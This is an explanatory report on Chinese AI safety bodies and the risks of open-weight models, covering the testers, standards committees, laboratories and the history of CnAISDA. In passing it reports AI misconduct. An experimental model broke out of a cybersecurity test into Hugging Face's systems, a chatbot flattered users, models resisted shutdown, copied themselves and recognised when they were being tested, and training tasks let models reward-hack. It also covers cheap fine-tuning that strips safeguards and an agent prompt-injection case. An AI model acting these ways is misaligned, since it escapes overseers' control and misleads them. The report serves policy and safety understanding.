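# Chinese AI safety research institutions and their work on the safety of open-source models

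## Why do open models pose a separate safety problem?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. China's leading developers release most of their strongest models this way. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, from start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai to large technology companies such as Alibaba. People outside China use these models too. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

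A much smaller set of Chinese institutions studies the risks of open models. State think tanks, government-backed laboratories, university institutes and a few independent organisations test the models and advise developers on when to publish weights. Keeping an open model safe differs from keeping a chatbot safe on its developer's own servers, because a developer loses most of its usual means of controlling a model once the weights are published.

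### Weights, and the two meanings of "open source"

The weights of a language model are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. They store what the model has learned, so anyone who has the file containing them and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's knowledge. Users of a closed model don't get the file. They send requests to the company's servers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, and receive only the answers.

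The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, lists seven levels of access to AI models. At the first level, no outsider can use the model. The next three are a hosted app, an API, and an API that lets customers train the model further. The fifth is downloadable weights. The sixth adds training data and code under a restrictive licence, and the seventh removes the restrictions. Only the seventh is open source in the strict sense, though experts still disagree about which components a developer must publish to qualify. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are at the fifth level, so outsiders can run, probe and modify them but cannot rebuild them or check what data they were trained on. The missing data and code make little difference to most of the risks discussed below,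 because those risks require only the weights.

Chinese writers use one word, *kaiyuan* (开源, "open source"), for nearly all of this. *Open-Source AI* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and its partners, defines it as publishing software, tools, frameworks, models or datasets so that others can use or develop them further, and contrasts it only with closed products and services. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, uses the term even more broadly. He told China Electronics News (2026) that open source is shifting from open code to open resources. The political slogan *kaiyuan kaifang* ("open source and openness") dates from 2017, and officials and state media have applied it to cloud computing, datasets and chip architecture as well as to models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. In practice, a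 Chinese "open-source model" is usually an open-weight one. The Open Source Initiative's *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era* reports that a team at the financial technology company Ant Group found this when it studied releases from January to August 2025, though the team still put "open source" in the title of its study. English usage is not much stricter; Hall calls the term an "imprecise but evocative shorthand".

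### What the developer gives up

Developers cannot recall an open model once they have released it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, which users download more than three million times a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* to show how much the developer of a closed model can still repair after a bad launch. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take an open model down, which stops casual users, but copies on private machines keep working. The developer can also release a corrected version, but it helps only the people who choose to install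 it.

The developer of an open model also cannot monitor its use once it runs on somebody else's hardware, because there is no traffic to inspect. The operator of an API, by contrast, can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Meinhardt and colleagues note that there is no complete central record of where open models go, so researchers rely on download counts and the number of modified versions that people upload, neither of which shows what anyone does with a model.

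Users can also run an open model without guardrails, the filters and monitors that a provider runs around a model. One example is a second program that reads each request and blocks apparent requests for help with a weapon. Some developers ship such tools with the weights, but users can leave them switched off.

The remaining safeguard is safety training, in which a developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so they are still there when someone downloads the model, but they are shallow. Tampering means changing a downloaded model, for instance through further training (fine-tuning), so that the safety training no longer works, and it can be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the experiments: Qi and colleagues weakened models' safety behaviour with a few hostile examples and even with ordinary harmless data,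 while Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Zhan and colleagues did something similar to a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service. A provider can close such a service, but nobody can stop people from fine-tuning weights that are already public.

People who want to misuse an open model don't all need the skill to remove its safeguards, because one person can alter the model and post the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. They also think an attacker with enough data and training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering harder.

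The best results so far on that measure come from keeping dangerous material out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model trained without certain biological texts resisted learning the subject more than ten times as well as models treated after training. Methods that try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject hold for only a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Filtering the training data seems to work for whole fields of science, but it is much less clear that it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge.

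### What openness offers in return

The safety problem is hard because open release also has benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities, small firms and poorer countries can study or adapt a model in depth only if they can download it. They can tune it for a language that no large company serves. A hospital or law office can run it on its own machines and keep confidential data in-house. Outsiders can look for flaws that the developer missed or did not disclose. Some safety research also depends on this access, because studying how a model arrives at an answer requires examining its internals. The release of R1 let independent teams do such research on a model close to the frontier.

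The same lack of restrictions can also help defenders. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall recounts that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code. The company finished the investigation with a Chinese open-weight model. One incident proves little about whether removing restrictions helps attackers or defenders more overall.

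### Frontier risks, and the question of what a release adds

Like their counterparts elsewhere, the Chinese safety bodies concentrate on frontier risks, which are severe harms that the most capable general models might cause. Four of these risks come up repeatedly.

- **Cyberattacks.** Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that attackers used one of its models for a largely automated campaign in 2025. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe a broad expectation among scientists that the much stronger hacking abilities of its later Claude Mythos Preview will spread within months, partly through open models.
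- **Biological and chemical misuse.** Several developers say that their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They have added safeguards to their closed models in response, and those safeguards are of the kind that open release strips away.
- **Large-scale manipulation.** In experiments, AI-written content can be as effective as content by people, and a model produces it in any quantity.
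- **Loss of control.** Here people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Today's systems lack the abilities this would take, though researchers have observed components of it, such as self-copying and resistance to shutdown, in test settings.

In the first three cases, someone uses the model to help them do harm, so it matters a great deal that safeguards can be removed. Loss of control doesn't require a malicious user, and its link to open release is weaker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese guidance of November 2026, leaves loss of control off its list of risks for lack of evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

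Altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This harm is grave and well documented, but it is not a frontier risk in the sense above. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no widespread case of catastrophic harm from open models and warns against taking this as proof of safety. The warning is fair because no one can see much of what happens to weights after they are downloaded, but this lack of visibility is not evidence that the danger is large either.

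It is better to judge a particular model by its marginal risk, the danger its release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a search engine or an older open model explains the same things just as well, releasing the new model adds little danger. This reasoning has favoured openness. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act later. The models it considered were much weaker than those of 2026, when Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimated that the best open models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

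The weakness of the concept is that its baseline rises with each release. If each release raises the chance of some serious attack by a tenth over what it was before, hardly anyone would block a single one, yet after seven the chance has almost doubled. Bengio, Clare and colleagues raise this objection, which is strongest when many developers are releasing similar models, because each can correctly say that its own adds almost no risk beyond a rival's model from last month. The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica sees the same competition as a reason for openness. He told Hall that if capable models are freely available anyway, holding back American developers will not keep such models from malicious users elsewhere. Both points can be true, since the first concerns the whole run of releases, which no single company controls.

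### Three things a test can measure

Safety tests of models fall into three kinds, and headlines often run them together.

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers might give it virology problems and compare its answers with those of experts, or have it attack a practice network and see how far it gets. The most telling version is the uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives its user or tries to avoid being replaced. A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections hold when somebody tries to get round them. In one large competition, participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

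A good result on one kind of safety test does not guarantee a good result on another. A model may refuse every dangerous request but still have dangerous knowledge, which makes it safe to talk to and possibly unsafe to publish. Another may comply with any request but know too little to help a criminal. An open-weight model's refusal rate applies only to the version offered for download. To learn what the release makes possible, testers have to tamper with the model themselves and then measure its capabilities. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, and reported that even the versions it had deliberately corrupted stayed below its threshold for high capability. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe the practice as uncommon, and add that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Testing gives only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave.

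Propensity tests are also difficult because some models can recognise that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The evaluation company Apollo Research saw so much of it in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it declined to treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's real inclinations.

### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is hard to translate because it can mean either "safety" or "security", depending on the context. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. According to Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), when Chinese documents apply *anquan* to AI, it can refer to extreme risks, the protection of models against hackers, or "content security", which means keeping politically sensitive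 material out of a model's answers. The word also covers data protection.

Content control is the most heavily regulated sense of "safety" in China. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued standards that name 31 risks for developers to guard against. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. For *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the China Media Project used a third-party service to ask a version of DeepSeek's R1 about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and got a stock reply about the government's care for the culture of all ethnic groups. Getting this reply through a third-party service suggests that the behaviour comes from the model's weights and does not depend on a filter at DeepSeek.

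Observers disagree about whether Chinese officials also mean catastrophic risk when they use the word *anquan*. The China Media Project thinks that Western observers see more agreement than there is, because political control comes first. Sheehan has evidence for a real shift. When the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in July 2024, it listed this among threats to public safety, near food and drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Individual documents are easier to classify because they describe specific tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, measures, among other things, whether models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Those tests and the regulator's 2,000 questions both count as *anquan* testing, but a model that does well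 on the questions could still be very capable of hacking.

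## Which Chinese organisations study AI safety?

Most Chinese organisations that study AI safety are part of the state or funded largely by it. They include a think tank under the industry ministry, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, several government-backed laboratories, and research groups at leading universities. A few small organisations outside the state rely on client work or donations. These organisations study AI safety in general, and open-weight models are one part of that work.

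### The search for a Chinese counterpart

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes (AISIs) in late 2023, but China did not, so foreign institutes had no obvious partner there. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, identifies the nearest equivalents. IAPS searched English-language writing on Chinese AI policy, Chinese search engines and government websites for bodies that did at least one of an AISI's three jobs: technical research (including tests of models), standards, and cooperation at home or abroad. The bodies also had to be part of the government or close to it, which excluded most university laboratories, companies and independent groups. The review therefore suggests whom a foreign government might talk to, but does not rank research.

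The researchers judged five bodies most promising. They recommended the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) for evaluations, the committee TC260 for standards, and Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and an institute at Tsinghua University seemed useful mainly for cooperation.

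The selection of five organisations excludes two powerful candidates, the Cyberspace Administration of China and Peng Cheng Laboratory. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, which gives it more direct power over developers than any of the five has, but it is also the country's main online censor. Peng Cheng Laboratory's director, Gao Wen, has warned about severe AI accidents, but the laboratory has close links to the Chinese military.

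China later launched an official counterpart, the network CnAISDA, in February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In August 2025, IAPS added a note that the review already described most of the network's members.

### The industry ministry's testers

CAICT grew out of a telecommunications research institute founded in 1957 and is now a think tank for the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has tested AI products since 2018. It also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include private firms and universities. IAPS thinks this role probably gives CAICT considerable influence over the industry.

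CAICT calls its testing platform Fangsheng, after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. The platform checks a model's answers for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". It also checks for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which may be an attempt to catch early signs of loss of control. That would be a weak test, because a model can produce appeals for rights without being able to escape control, and a more capable model might withhold them.

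In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests that it launched in 2024. The new version adds tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to *AI Safety in China #26* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. Concordia AI is a small safety organisation in Beijing. Version 2.0 also adds tests for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and for sectors such as energy and finance.

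CAICT has announced such tests faster than it has run them. The results it published during 2025 covered only hallucinations (facts that a model makes up) and the security of coding models, and its programme for the first half of 2026 included only part of the new list. Its priorities may explain the gap. An earlier issue of the newsletter, *AI Safety in China #24*, summarises a report in which CAICT acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. In July 2026 the authorities began work on another state-led benchmark. The concerns that Chen (2026) lists for it in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* are again near-term ones, such as data leaks and hallucinations.

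CAICT's tests are voluntary. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 round. A company can show a good score to its customers, but CAICT itself has usually published results without naming the models. Anonymity may make companies more willing to submit a model that might do badly, but it also means that people can't use the published results to choose which open-weight model to download.

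### The standards committee and its new working group

TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, was set up in 2002. It publishes documents ranging from voluntary guidance to national standards. In September 2024 it published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers bias and privacy as well as AI assistance with biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control. It has revised the framework every September since.

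Severe risks get less coverage in TC260's more authoritative documents. In February 2024 the committee issued technical guidance on testing generative AI that encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement, but included no tests for them. When TC260 began turning the guidance into a national standard, it dropped the language on long-term risks from the draft and kept the tests for bias, privacy and political content.

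On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a dedicated AI Safety Working Group, known as WG9. Until then, *AI Safety in China #26* explains, a group for emerging technologies had handled most AI safety work alongside subjects such as quantum computing. The chair of WG9 is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has four vice-chairs:

- Zhang Zhen, from CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team
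- Wei Kai, from CAICT
- Sheng Xiaobao, from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security
- Hou Yuanwei, from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also wanted to explore whether countries could recognise each other's evaluation results, so that developers would not have to repeat the same test in every market. TC260's priorities for the year, published four days later, were more ordinary. They include grading the security of AI applications, rules for human-like AI services, agent safety, data protection and guardrails. They do not include open-weight release, and guardrails do not come with a downloaded model.

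Zhou's appointment put a scientist known for his warnings about severe AI risk in charge of work that the state's security bodies also want to shape. Three of his four deputies come from cybersecurity or the police, and the committee answers to the Cyberspace Administration. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, Lee (2026) places that regulator and the Ministry of State Security on the side of "control" in Chinese AI policy, and CAICT's parent ministry on the side of "speed". Lee thinks the people in China who worry mainly about frontier risks have far less institutional authority than either side. If Lee is right, WG9 gives them a useful position, but other people still decide most of the binding rules.

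### Laboratories that build models and test them

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, produces more safety research than China's other government-backed laboratories. Its main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and advance the technology, and it trains its own large models. Safety became prominent in its work under Zhou, who took over as director in 2024. The laboratory's approach is based on what it calls the AI-45° Law, the idea that safety should improve at the same rate as capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph. Its frontier risk framework uses "red lines" for outcomes that must never happen and "yellow lines" for early warnings.

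Much of its influence comes from tools that others use. OpenCompass, its widely used evaluation platform, includes some safety tests that other groups designed. SALAD-Bench, one of its own test sets, has more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malware, attacks on infrastructure and psychological manipulation. Another, FLAMES, checks whether a model's answers fit both common standards of harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony.

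The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which is two years older, opened in November 2018 with money from the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. It also develops large models. Its evaluation platform, FlagEval, mostly measures ability. The "safety and values" part checks whether a model will help with crimes or cyberattacks, reveal private information, or "maliciously slander[] the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). As of 2024, it had no test of whether a model could cause harm on its own. Two senior BAAI figures, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, have spoken of extreme risks from AI. But IAPS concluded that the academy had contributed more by bringing Chinese and foreign scientists together than through its technical work.

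The youngest of the three, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is the closest to an AISI in name and purpose. In 2024, the governments of Beijing and Shanghai each set up a body to assess advanced AI and help write safety standards. These bodies may have hoped to become China's official institute. The Beijing institute's director is Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned of extreme risks at many international meetings. He also announced a separate Chinese AI Safety Network in 2024. Its website was only in English at the time, so it seemed more like a contact point for foreigners than a place for Chinese researchers to meet.

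### University institutes and research groups

Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, founded in 2020, studies policy and does no technical testing. Its dean, Xue Lan, is a policy scholar who advises the government and co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* with Bengio and others, published in *Science* in 2024. Its honorary chair is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Both can explain arguments about extreme risk to officials who would not read a technical paper. The institute runs an international forum on AI governance, and its staff take part in unofficial talks between Chinese and foreign experts.

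Much smaller groups, usually a professor and students, do the technical research. Concordia AI describes many of them in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). At Peking University, Yang Yaodong works on alignment, the attempt to make a model's behaviour match what people want, and has studied how a weaker model might correct a stronger one. Another group at the university found that it could use a language model's internal activity to identify the beliefs the model attributed to a character in a story.

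Fudan University's language-processing group has worked on "unlearning", on hidden marks that identify AI-written text, and on the risks of letting models use software tools. Fudan also has a governance centre. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), by two of the centre's research assistants, explains that report's findings for the centre's readers. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has at least two technical groups, and a professor from one of them joined an international team to study the dangers of AI agents in scientific laboratories. The university also led the report on open-source AI whose broad definition of *kaiyuan* appeared earlier. Song Haitao, who heads its AI research institute, is one of two Chinese members of the United Nations scientific panel on AI and serves in a personal capacity.

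These groups often work with companies and state bodies. In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China, and cybersecurity authorities warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make it leak its user's data. *AI Safety in China #26* lists the responses. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing University reported a vulnerability and supplied a fix. A Tsinghua team developed a security scheme with Ant Group, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute published an auditing tool. TC260 drafted a guide covering the software from installation to removal.

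### Outside the state

Concordia AI is the best-connected of the independent organisations. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads its international work, calls it a "Beijing based social enterprise" in her talk *AI Policy in China*. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, is the first-named author of the November 2026 framework on open-weight models. Concordia does research, advises companies, hosts meetings and takes part in policy discussions. It also runs a platform that tests leading models and tracks their risks over time, and launched a second version in Shanghai in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

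Concordia deals with developers and officials in both China and the United States. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), citing Politico, reports that a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco and met technology companies in New York and Washington in October 2026. Ng said that the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. In China, Concordia worked with CAICT in 2024 to collect examples of good practice in managing frontier risks.

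Fangcun AI is another outside tester. Reuters reported on its examination of a DeepSeek model in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (October 2026).

*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) describes a smaller, volunteer-style community that teaches courses, often to employees of AI companies, and is looking for donations. The group wants to find faults in the practice tasks that developers use to train models. A faulty task lets a model earn its reward by cheating, and the habit can carry over into other work. The group reports that two-thirds of the tasks in one set published by the phone maker Xiaomi leaked information through stored project history. It also estimates that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. This is a guess by people with good contacts and a financial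 interest, but it suggests why outsiders see a gap to fill.

Money is the main obstacle. Foundations and wealthy donors pay for much of the deeper safety research in the West. The journalist Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent researchers in China have "basically no money". EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) found no figures precise enough to check this. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, just under a tenth of the donations counted, but nobody has worked out how much went to AI safety. Foreign money is hard to bring in because an overseas nonprofit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and for a temporary project the funds must pass through the partner's bank account.

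Commercial safety firms have an easier time, because regulation brings them customers. Anyone who offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion must first file a safety assessment with the Cyberspace Administration. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* (2026), Corvino posed as a student start-up seeking help with the assessment on Taobao, China's largest shopping site. Sellers quoted him 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare the paperwork, and one promised a full refund if the regulator rejected it. More serious firms such as RealAI sell attack testing and monitoring, and publish research on topics including loss of control. RealAI would not tell him how many customers it has.

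The filing rules mainly concern political and social content. A company that builds on an open Chinese model has less work to do to comply, because the base model has already passed review. The rules therefore create demand for safety work on such content, but very little for tests of what a model could do after someone tampers with it.

### How much research there is, and how Concordia counts it

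Concordia's series *State of AI Safety in China* provides the only running count of Chinese safety research. The first edition, published in October 2023 when the organisation was still called Concordia Consulting, was about 160 pages long, according to the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. New editions followed in May 2024, in 2025 and in July 2026.

For the 2024 edition, Concordia collected papers and preprints (papers posted before a journal or conference accepts them) to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. It kept only those about large general models or AI models for science. It found an average of 6 papers a month in the seven months from spring 2023, and nearly 15 a month in the next six. According to EconoTimes, the figures in the 2026 edition were about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

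The rise is large enough to be real, but the figures are not fully comparable because the early ones are averages over several months and the later ones are for single months, which can jump when a conference deadline is near. The rule about large models also excludes much research. *The State of AI Safety in China* attributes the small number of papers on interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, partly to the use of smaller models in much of this research.

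Concordia counts research groups differently, using the last two or three names on each paper, which usually belong to the senior people who guided the work. In 2024 it counted a group as "key" if at least one of its researchers was listed in those positions on three or more frontier safety papers. There were 11 such groups, down from 13 key groups in October 2023. The number fell because Concordia had made its criteria stricter, not because the field had shrunk. It dropped five groups with too few recent papers, merged two Tsinghua teams that had the same leader, and added four new groups.

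The 2026 edition lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to about one paper in ten. Some of the increase in groups may be due to the increase in papers, because a fixed threshold of three papers is easier to reach when everyone publishes more. A count of papers also does not show whether any developer used the results.

### What "independent" can mean

It helps to set the bodies side by side with the people who pay for them.

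| Body | Type | Who pays | Main safety output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Ministry think tank | Industry ministry | Fangsheng platform, AI Safety Benchmark |
| TC260 | Standards committee | The state, under the internet regulator's supervision | Governance framework, testing standards |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory | Mainly the state | Risk framework, test sets, research papers |
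| BAAI | Government-backed laboratory | Beijing city and the science ministry | FlagEval, expert meetings |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | City-backed institute | Beijing city | Safety assessment, auditing tools |
| Tsinghua's governance institute | University policy institute | University | Policy research, expert dialogues |
| Groups at Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Peking | University research groups | Universities and research grants | Technical papers |
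| Concordia AI | Social enterprise | Clients, including DeepSeek; other income unclear | Model tests, risk monitoring, the yearly survey |
| Fangcun AI | Outside tester | Unclear | Model tests |

None of these bodies is as independent of the state as a Western charity might be. Lee observes that the rival ministries all answer to the same Party centre, and the universities and nonprofits also work under Party leadership. Independence from the developer is a more realistic standard, and it depends on who pays for a test, who picks the model and who can stop publication.

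No AI company owns CAICT, but its parent ministry is supposed to speed up the adoption of AI, and CAICT relies on companies to volunteer, so it has little reason to embarrass them by name. Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI can test rivals' models without permission when the weights are public. They also build models themselves, so readers have good reason to want a second opinion when they rank their own models against other people's. University researchers have the most freedom to choose a subject, though many write papers with employees of the companies whose products they study.

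DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia says that it designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, that the two sides agreed the fee beforehand regardless of the outcome, and that DeepSeek did not review, change or veto the findings. This arrangement rules out the most blatant ways a client could influence a report, but Concordia, like any consultancy, still has an interest in being hired again. Open-weight models offer a partial remedy that closed models do not, because anyone with enough computing power and skill can download the same weights and repeat the test without asking DeepSeek or Concordia.

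## How do the Chinese institutions fit into the history of AI safety institutes?

Chinese scientists were writing about controlling advanced AI four years before any country had an AI safety institute. In May 2019, BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. The principles called for AI systems that stay controllable and for long-term research on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They weren't binding and didn't lead to a testing body. BAAI, both universities and the Academy's Institute of Automation later helped found CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

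The government adopted similar language two years later, in 2021, when a committee of science ministry advisers chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this history. The binding rules of those years instead dealt mainly with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and politically sensitive chatbot answers.

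In 2023 Chinese experts began to sign foreign warnings about AI. In May several signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October some of China's best-known AI scientists joined Western colleagues in signing an open letter from Oxford that called for coordinated global action on safety research.

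Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November and invited China despite fierce opposition. A vice minister of science and technology led the Chinese delegation, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States announced the first two AISIs at the summit, while China announced nothing comparable. The AISIs were new government teams whose technical staff would test models themselves, for instance to see whether a chatbot makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 full-time staff.

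### A network without China

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project, describes how the institutes were then linked together. Chinese representatives attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, but China was not among the countries that agreed there to build an international network of AISIs. The US Commerce Department hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. A few Chinese experts joined some sessions as individuals.

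Nobody has explained on the record why China was absent. DigiChina lists three guesses that observers made in private: Chinese bureaucracy moved too slowly, the organisers wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Beijing feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

Events inside China lend some support to the guess about bureaucracy. At BAAI's annual conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AISI, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. In July, the Communist Party leadership called for AI safety oversight. Several groups then seem to have competed for the role. Beijing and Shanghai set up their municipal institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. In September, Yi Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". No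 official announcement came for months. This rivalry could have delayed China's participation even if every foreign organiser had wanted to include it, though the organisers may also have been reluctant.

Meanwhile, Canada, France and India divided the job among existing organisations, whereas Britain and the United States had each built one new agency. France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, and neither mentioned that people might struggle to control advanced AI.

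### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA first appeared publicly at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the summit as Xi Jinping's special representative. He was much more senior than the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) also notes that China signed the summit's final statement, while Britain and the United States did not.

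The association's Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Its English name puts safety before development and uses "association" instead of "network". Singer and colleagues think the English order may be meant for foreigners who care about safety, and the Chinese order for officials who care about growth. They also suggest that "association" may have helped avoid confusion with the international network that China had not joined.

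At the launch the association circulated a document with six proposals. The association wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, with the world's AISIs sharing good practice and discussing common risks. It also calls on scientists and governments to agree on red lines. In the English text, it proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that could bring catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text calls only for early warnings about such systems and mentions no thresholds. The Chinese text also says that the international community should have the means to restrain the distribution and operation of dangerous models. For open-weight models, those means exist only before release, a difficulty the document does not discuss.

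### Eight members and no laboratory

CnAISDA has eight founding members. The previous section introduced five of them: BAAI, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peking University and Tsinghua University. The other three are the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor; the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a state-backed laboratory under the computer scientist Andrew Yao; and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a second think tank under the industry ministry.

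Unlike the association's other members, CCID has little history in AI safety. It mostly does research and support work for industry, including coordinating more than twenty bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may be there to handle administration, or to represent industry's interests among members who lean towards safety. The municipal institutes in Beijing and Shanghai are not members, although Zeng, who directs the Beijing institute, is among the association's listed experts.

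The association had not announced a director when it launched, and its website listed ten experts without describing their roles. Three people have done most of the public speaking about it. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and has warned that humanity will be "eliminated" if it does nothing about AI. Xue Lan introduced the association in Paris. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, presented it to foreign readers in the *South China Morning Post* as China's equivalent of an AISI, though its website did not name her.

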